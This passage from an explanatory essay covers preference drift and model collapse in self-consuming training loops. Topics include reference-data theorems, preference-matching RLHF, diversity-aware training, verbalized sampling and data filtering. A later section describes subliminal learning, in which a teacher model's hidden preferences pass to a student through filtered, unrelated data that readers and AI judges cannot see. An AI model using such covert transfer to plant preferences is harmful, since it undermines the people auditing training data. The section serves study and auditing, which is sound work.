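If the developer also suspects a reward, they need four versions. Suppose coffee's share is 60 percent with neither the recycled answers nor the suspected reward, 65 percent with only the recycled answers, 68 percent with only the reward and 80 percent with both. The recycled answers then add 5 points alone and 12 points with the reward, so each strengthens the other's effect.

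One training run per version is not enough, because copying errors push each run in a random direction. If runs of the same version typically differ from their average by 3 points, detecting a 5-point effect takes about seven runs of each version. That would be very expensive for a large commercial model, so developers would probably have to use smaller ones. They would also have to repeat the training over several generations to see whether the effect grows. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) describes a multi-generation experiment with image generators, in which one series was trained only on synthetic pictures and another on a mix of synthetic and real ones.

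Outsiders can sometimes compare model versions that a developer has published. Karouzos and colleagues compared three branches of Olmo 3 that share a base model. In one branch, supervised fine-tuning on answers from two other models removed 62 percent of the base model's variety of meaning. In a branch with more varied sources, the loss at that stage was 38 percent. Versions trained by reinforcement learning alone, without imitating any answers, lost 7 percent. This suggests that a narrow range of synthetic sources causes much of the loss, but the branches also differ in other ways. For example, the branch with more varied sources started from the one that had already narrowed.

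Marking a model's outputs and looking for the mark in later models takes fewer resources. A text watermark uses a secret key to make a model slightly favour certain tokens. Models fine-tuned on watermarked text learn the watermark, according to earlier research cited in *Break Step* (2026). A developer could therefore watermark one version's answers and test whether the next version favours the same tokens.

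Even a faint trace of a watermark is detectable. If the watermark's key favours half of the vocabulary, about 50 percent of the tokens in unmarked text are favoured, and about 20,000 roughly independent tokens are enough to distinguish 51 percent from 50. However, *Break Step* warns that reusing a random seed can leave an accidental watermark, which a model trained on its own outputs then learns. Testers should therefore also check for the mark in a model that never saw the marked data.

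An unusual word can also help trace a model's outputs into later models. OpenAI, for example, followed the word "goblin" from rewarded answers into fine-tuning data and a later model. Such a trace proves that outputs reached the next model, but not that they changed its preferences. To test whether they did, a developer could use the trace to decide which data to leave out, train the model again, and check whether its preferences change.

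## What can prevent or slow drift and narrowing?

Developers can change each generation's training data, the training objective, how they prompt the finished model, and how they check outputs before the next model trains on them. Earlier sections described three remedies. Keeping old data reduces how much of each copying error passes to the next generation, letting one group make each choice from a large pool preserves minority favourites, and foresighted policy optimization adjusts a policy's reward to account for errors in its judge. Of the remaining remedies, reference data has the most theory behind it.

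### Mixing in reference data

In a loop with curation and reference data, each new model learns

$$p_{t+1}(x) = (1-s)\,p_{\mathrm{ref}}(x) + s\,p_t(x)\,H(x)$$

The second term is never negative, so every answer keeps at least $1-s$ times its share of the reference data. If 40 percent of the reference answers are tea and $s = 0.2$, tea's share never falls below 32 percent, however strongly people prefer coffee.

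Ferbach and colleagues prove two theorems about this loop when the first model matches the reference data. The first says that curation still raises the average reward above its starting level:

$$\mathbb{E}_{p_t}[e^{r}] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{p_{\mathrm{ref}}}[e^{r}] + s(1-s)^2\,\frac{K-1}{K}\,\frac{\mathrm{Var}_{p_{\mathrm{ref}}}[e^{r}]}{e^{r_*}}$$

The second limits how far the model can move. One round of selection multiplies an output's probability by at most $K$. If no output is currently more than $m$ times as common as in the reference data, then after the next round none is more than $(1-s) + sKm$ times as common. When $s$ is below $1/K$, this factor never exceeds $(1-s)/(1-sK)$, and therefore

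$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_t \,\|\, p_{\mathrm{ref}}) \;\le\; \log\frac{1-s}{1-sK}$$

With pools of four and $s = 0.2$, no output can become more than four times as common as in the reference data, and the divergence stays below $\log 4$, or about 1.39. The divergence bound is too loose to be useful for the drink question, because a model that dropped tea completely would have a divergence of only 0.51. The loop settles at 62 percent coffee, with a divergence below 0.001. The fourfold limit is more informative for rare outputs, since a style that makes up one picture in a thousand can't grow beyond four in a thousand.

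The second theorem gives no limit when $s$ is $1/K$ or more, but the loop can still settle. The table shows where it settles with very large pools, a 60–40 preference for coffee, and reference data that is 60 percent coffee.

| Synthetic share ($s$) | Coffee's final share (%) | Guaranteed minimum for tea (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 62 | 32 |
| 0.5 | 68 | 20 |
| 0.8 | 81 | 8 |
| 0.9 | 89 | 4 |
| 1 | 100 | 0 |

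Reference data therefore stops the drift at some point but doesn't bring the model back to 60 percent.

Ferbach and colleagues mixed real photographs into their CIFAR-10 experiment at $s = 1/3$. The ten classes stayed about equally common, but the average reward still rose before levelling off. The researchers kept one generated picture in 20. If each picture appeared in only one pool, the pools held 20 pictures, and the second theorem would apply only below $s = 0.05$. So the loop was probably stable well outside the range the theorem covers.

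For loops without curation, Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *A Theoretical Perspective*, bound the shift that builds up over $i$ generations. It is at most the shift from a single generation multiplied by

$$\frac{1-s^{i}}{1-s}$$

With $s = 0.9$, the total never exceeds ten generations' worth, while with $s$ close to 1 it grows by almost a full generation's worth each time. The result also requires that changing one example in the original data has little effect on later models. Synthetic data also helps in this analysis, because a larger training set reduces each model's own error. The best amount of synthetic data is therefore larger when real data is scarce.

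### When people's tastes follow the model

If people come to like what the model shows them, the reference data has to restrain both the model and the public. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* proves that the loop then reaches the same final state from every starting point if

$$s\,(L_p + 2L_w) < 1, \qquad L_p = 2e^{2\tau}(2+e^{2\tau}), \qquad L_w = 2\tau e^{4\tau}$$

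As before, $\tau$ sets how strongly taste influences choice. $L_p$ limits how much one round of selection can magnify a small difference between two models, and $L_w$ does the same for a small difference in taste. If $s$ is small enough, both differences shrink, and any two loops converge to the same model and taste.

The condition allows very little synthetic data. At $\tau = 1$, $L_p$ is about 139 and $L_w$ about 109, so $s$ has to be below 0.28 percent. At $\tau = 5$, the value in the paper's main experiments, the limit is about one synthetic example in ten billion.

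These constants describe the worst case, and the paper says that larger shares can work in practice. The two-drink loop shows how much larger. With very large pools and reference data split evenly between coffee and tea, it has a single final state whenever

$$s \le \frac{2}{2+\tau}$$

That allows a synthetic share of up to 67 percent at $\tau = 1$ and 29 percent at $\tau = 5$. Above the limit, whichever of coffee or tea was ahead at the start again comes to dominate, though not completely. With $\tau = 2.2$ and $s = 0.8$, the model ends up suggesting that drink 88 percent of the time.

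The image experiments were also stable far above the proven limit. At $s = 0.1$, the classes stayed close to equal for 20 rounds whether the simulated users first preferred airplanes or cats. At $s = 0.5$, airplanes levelled off at about half of the pictures, and at $s = 0.8$ the reference data only slightly reduced the airplanes' dominance. However, the users' tastes hardly changed in those 20 rounds, so the experiments don't show where slowly changing tastes would end up.

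### Choosing what the reference data contains

Reference data doesn't have to mirror the public. The co-evolution paper proposes a method for choosing it, in which the developer sets a minimum final share $\theta$ for each kind of output worth protecting and estimates what an example of each kind costs to collect. The method then assumes the worst case, that the selected synthetic data contains none of the protected outputs. For simple categories, the reference data must then supply the whole minimum:

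$$(1-s)\,p_{\mathrm{ref}}(x) \ge \theta_x$$

For each $s$, finding the cheapest reference data is a linear program, which computers solve quickly. The developer solves it for a range of values of $s$ and picks the cheapest result.

The researchers tried to keep frogs, horses, ships and trucks at 8 percent or more while the simulated users preferred airplanes. They assigned invented costs of 25 to 30 per picture to these four classes and 1 to 16 to the others. The table shows the percentages after 20 rounds.

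| Reference data | $s$ | Cost per round | Frogs | Horses | Ships | Trucks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All classes equal | 0.5 | 41,000 | 6.7 | 7.7 | 5.9 | 6.7 |
| All classes equal | 0.2 | 65,600 | 11.2 | 11.3 | 9.7 | 10.5 |
| Designed | 0.67 | 44,043 | 8.4 | 11.3 | 8.8 | 9.2 |

The designed data met the target and cost a third less than the equal mixture that also met it. The saving comes mainly from leaving out other classes. The method's reference data contained no birds, cats, deer or dogs, so nothing protected them. Little of the saving comes from using more synthetic data. Each round had 5,000 training pictures, so the guarantee requires 400 real pictures of each protected class whatever $s$ is, and those alone cost 44,000.

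A developer therefore has to know in advance what might disappear. *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (2026) cites an argument that low-resource languages and marginalised communities are often thinly covered in the data and may be affected earlier than others. Protecting a minority can also require reference data that overrepresents it. To guarantee tea a 30 percent share at $s = 0.5$, 60 percent of the reference answers would have to be tea, although only 40 percent of the public prefers it.

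### Rewarding the right amount of variety

Reference data limits the effect of selection but leaves the training objective as it was. Xiao and colleagues change the objective so that the best policy reproduces the reward model's 60–40 split. They look for a function $R$ of an answer's probability that makes

$$\sum_i \pi_i\,\bigl(r_i + R(\pi_i)\bigr)$$

largest when each $\pi_i$ is proportional to $e^{r_i}$. At the maximum, moving a little probability from one answer to another gains nothing, so $r_i + R(\pi_i) + \pi_i R'(\pi_i)$ must be the same for every answer. A policy that matches preferences has $r_i = \log \pi_i$ plus a constant. Substituting this gives

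$$R(\pi) + \pi R'(\pi) = -\log \pi + \text{constant} \quad\Rightarrow\quad R(\pi) = -\log \pi + C_1 + \frac{C_2}{\pi}$$

The terms with $C_1$ and $C_2$ add the same amount to every policy's total, so they don't affect which policy is best. The remaining part, the average of $-\log \pi$, is the policy's entropy. The method, preference matching RLHF, therefore maximises expected reward plus entropy. With a reward gap of 0.41 between coffee and tea, always suggesting coffee scores 0.41, an even split scores 0.90, and a 60–40 split scores 0.92, the highest possible.

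Because this objective doesn't include the starting model, preference matching returns to 60–40 in every generation, while standard RLHF moves further towards coffee whenever a generation starts from the last one. This works only if the entropy term has a weight of exactly 1. At half that weight, the best policy suggests coffee 69 percent of the time.

The method produced unreadable text when applied directly to language models. Nearly all possible strings of tokens are meaningless, and the entropy term rewards the model for spreading probability over them. The perplexity of OPT-1.3B's answers rose to 2,344, compared with about 7 after standard RLHF. Xiao and colleagues therefore use the entropy term only for answers whose probability under the starting model is above a threshold. For the rest, they keep the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model.

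This conditional version reduced the divergence between the policy's preferences and the reward model's from 2.23 to 1.57 for Llama-2-7B and from 1.16 to 0.68 for OPT-1.3B. These are each model's largest relative improvements among the three values of $\beta$ tested. At $\beta = 0.1$, the divergence for Llama-2-7B fell only from 1.53 to 1.33.

In the run that reached 1.57, the average answer grew from 108 to 254 tokens and perplexity rose from 4.82 to 5.64. A longer answer usually has a lower probability, so it gets a larger entropy bonus, which may explain why the answers grew. Xiao and colleagues suggest that entropy fell despite the bonus because the threshold concentrates the model on the answers above it. They limit the goal to questions of opinion or taste.

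### Newer diversity-aware training

Many methods from 2025 and 2026 reward variety more directly. The survey *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes DivPO, which selects training answers that are good but rare; CRPO, which rewards novelty and surprise alongside usefulness; and Spectrum Tuning, which trains on varied valid answers to the same request. *PRISM* (2026) lists reinforcement learning methods that give bonuses for rare outcomes or for variety in wording or meaning, and others that use "mass-covering" divergences.

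A mass-covering divergence reverses the order of the two models in the KL penalty, so the penalty becomes infinite if the trained model completely drops any of the starting model's answers. Suppose a model starts by suggesting coffee 60 percent of the time and tea 40 percent, and trains on a 60–40 preference for coffee with $\beta = 0.1$. The best policy then suggests tea 8.5 percent of the time, which is more than the 1.1 percent under the usual penalty but still far below 40 percent.

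Bonuses for rarity can also make outputs too varied. If the entropy term in preference matching had a weight of 2, coffee's share would fall to 55 percent, and a very large bonus would make both drinks equally common whatever people preferred. This is a reason to measure variety against a target, as *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* does. For tasks with right and wrong answers, *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026) warns that a new solution can pass every check and still be risky or expensive. It recommends reporting correctness and costs alongside the number of distinct solutions.

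More varied training data doesn't prevent narrowing by itself. According to *PRISM*, research on reasoning and programming shows that adding more solutions to the data helps little if training still leads the model to rely mostly on one approach.

### Asking the model for a distribution

Users can recover some variety without retraining the model. Zhang and colleagues propose verbalized sampling, in which the user prompts the model for several answers, usually five, with a probability for each. A program can then draw one answer at random according to those probabilities. If the model lists coffee at 0.6 and tea at 0.4, users get tea 40 percent of the time, even if the model always suggests coffee when prompted for one drink.

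This works because a narrowed model gives the most typical response to whatever prompt it receives. A request for one joke therefore gets a familiar joke, while a request for a distribution gets a distribution, which can approximate the one the model learned in pretraining. When the researchers asked Claude 4 Sonnet to name US states with probabilities, the probabilities averaged over ten trials came close to how often each state appeared in a large pretraining dataset, with a KL divergence of 0.12. Asking for a state directly mostly produced California and Texas.

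In creative writing, verbalized sampling produced 1.6 to 2.1 times as much diversity as direct prompting. It recovered about two thirds of the base model's diversity, and people rated the results 25.7 percent higher. Larger models benefited more. Quality fell when the prompt asked for too many answers at once.

The probabilities may not be the reason verbalized sampling helps. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that verbalized sampling did about as well as asking for all the answers, or worse. On a set of simple questions with up to 100 answers each, GPT-4o reached 93 percent coverage when asked for all the answers and 87 percent with verbalized sampling, while a small Llama model reached 92 and 94 percent, respectively. The test measured how many answers appeared, not whether their proportions were right. A plain list names coffee and tea once each, so drawing from it at random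 would pick each equally often.

The stated probabilities also reflect how often things appear in text, which can differ from how many people like them. The method doesn't change the model itself, so it affects a training loop only if developers use it to generate the synthetic data. Later selection can still narrow that data.

### Filtering and labelling synthetic data

Filters that remove faulty outputs can stop errors from accumulating, but many filters also select for taste. *Generating on Generated* (2025) attributes collapse in image generators partly to defective pictures and removes them using three automatic scores: how well a picture fits its prompt, how beautiful it is, and how much people would like it. The first score mainly catches errors. The other two select for taste, so they can cause the narrowing that the filter is meant to prevent.

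Filtering only for quality can still change the mix of outputs, as selecting images by a classifier's confidence changed the mix of classes. If 95 percent of coffee suggestions and 90 percent of tea suggestions pass a grammar check, ten rounds with $s = 1$ raise coffee's share from 60 to 72 percent. The developer can avoid this shift by filtering each kind of answer separately and then restoring the original proportions, but only for differences the developer tracks.

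Labels matter because reference data works only if it comes from outside the loop. Suppose a developer mixes equal amounts of synthetic and supposedly human text, but models wrote 35 percent of the supposedly human half, the share Pew Research Center found among dated web pages published since ChatGPT's release. The mix is then 67.5 percent synthetic instead of 50. If the hidden synthetic text has gone through the same selection as the rest, coffee settles at 74 percent instead of 68.

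Fu and colleagues note that synthetic content is hard to detect reliably. Developers can record or watermark their own models' outputs and remove matches from later web crawls. They need other companies' help to do the same for those companies' models, and exact matching can miss reworded text.

### Preferences hidden in unrelated data

Accurate labels and filters still wouldn't catch everything, because a model can pass on a preference through data that never mentions it. Cloud and colleagues reported this effect, called subliminal learning, in 2025. Nief, Fu and colleagues repeated the procedure in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026). They instructed a "teacher" model to love an animal and had it continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discarded every answer that contained anything except numbers and fine-tuned a "student" model on 10,000 of the rest. The student never saw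 the instruction, yet in some cases it named that animal as its favourite far more often than before fine-tuning.

Cloud and colleagues' explanation applies only when the teacher and student start from the same base model. Under certain conditions, learning to imitate the teacher's outputs then moves the student's parameters in the teacher's direction, whatever the outputs are about. They found no transfer when they tested models with different starting points. Many training loops do use a shared base model, because developers often fine-tune successive versions from the same pretrained model.

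*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) reports transfer without this condition, between models that differ in starting parameters, pretraining data, size and architecture. In some of its experiments, the student learned from the teacher's full probabilities for each next token, which carry more information than the text alone. The paper also cites a demonstration that preferences can pass between model families through filtered ordinary text. Choosing a teacher from another family may therefore reduce the risk but doesn't eliminate it.

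Researchers disagree about how much this matters in practice. Nief and colleagues found the effect fragile. They used LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that saves computation by training a small add-on and leaving the original parameters fixed. The effect was strongest at intermediate add-on sizes and vanished when they trained the whole model. It also depended on the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede a conversation. A Qwen model's rate of naming wolves rose from 9 to 50 percent when they used its usual system prompt in both training and testing, but only to 13 percent when they omitted the prompt from testing. However, *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* found transfer in a small model trained in full.

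Developers can't rely on reading the data to catch these biases. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) describes several kinds of transfer that leave little or no trace for human readers or AI judges. One of them, logit-linear selection, passes on a bias merely by choosing among existing examples, so a biased filter could have the same effect. OpenAI removed the visible sign of the goblin habit when it filtered creature words out of its training data, but traces of the preference may have remained in other answers.

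Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, suggest examining how training data would change a model rather than examining the data's content. They biased some teacher models by adding a fixed vector to their internal activity. The parameter changes that training on these teachers' data would cause were correlated with that vector. This could become an audit method, but a developer looking for an unknown preference wouldn't have a vector to compare with. For now, developers can avoid teachers with known biases and test the student model's preferences directly once it is trained.

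### Can an anchor freeze outdated values?

Reference data from before chatbots is the least likely to contain synthetic text, but it also reflects what people thought at the time. Suppose the public goes from preferring coffee 60 to 40 to preferring tea 60 to 40, while the reference data still contains 60 percent coffee. With large pools and $s = 0.5$, the model settles at an even split. With more reference data, at $s = 0.2$, it still suggests coffee 57 percent of the time. The second model is more outdated, but it is the better result by the standard of the stability theorems, which is closeness to the reference data.

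Developers can replace the reference data. The co-evolution paper shows that with enough reference data, the model's final state depends on that data and $s$, regardless of where the model started. If the developer updates the data to match the public's 40 percent coffee, the model at $s = 0.5$ moves to 32 percent. Mixing old and new answers equally gives 41 percent, which is closer to 40, but only because the old answers happen to offset the extra weight that selection gives the new majority.

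Removing the anchor wouldn't keep values up to date either, because values can freeze without any old data. With fixed preferences and $s = 1$, the new majority's drink takes over completely. But if people's tastes follow the model, an old model can hold back or reverse a change in public opinion, as when a model that mostly suggested tea turned a coffee-drinking public into tea drinkers.

An anchor can also be unrepresentative from the start. Ferbach and colleagues point out that the ratings behind LAION-Aesthetics came from a mostly Western, educated group, and they think JourneyDB probably has a similar bias. The starting model, which serves as the anchor in standard RLHF, has the same problem, and its skewed preferences carry over to the trained model.

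Collecting new answers from a broad panel of people would address both problems, but the surveys would have to be repeated. If chatbots have influenced the panel's views, updating the reference data also feeds that influence back into the models. So if the share of people who prefer tea rises from 40 to 60 percent in a new survey, the developer has to decide whether to update the model to match or keep it closer to the older answers.
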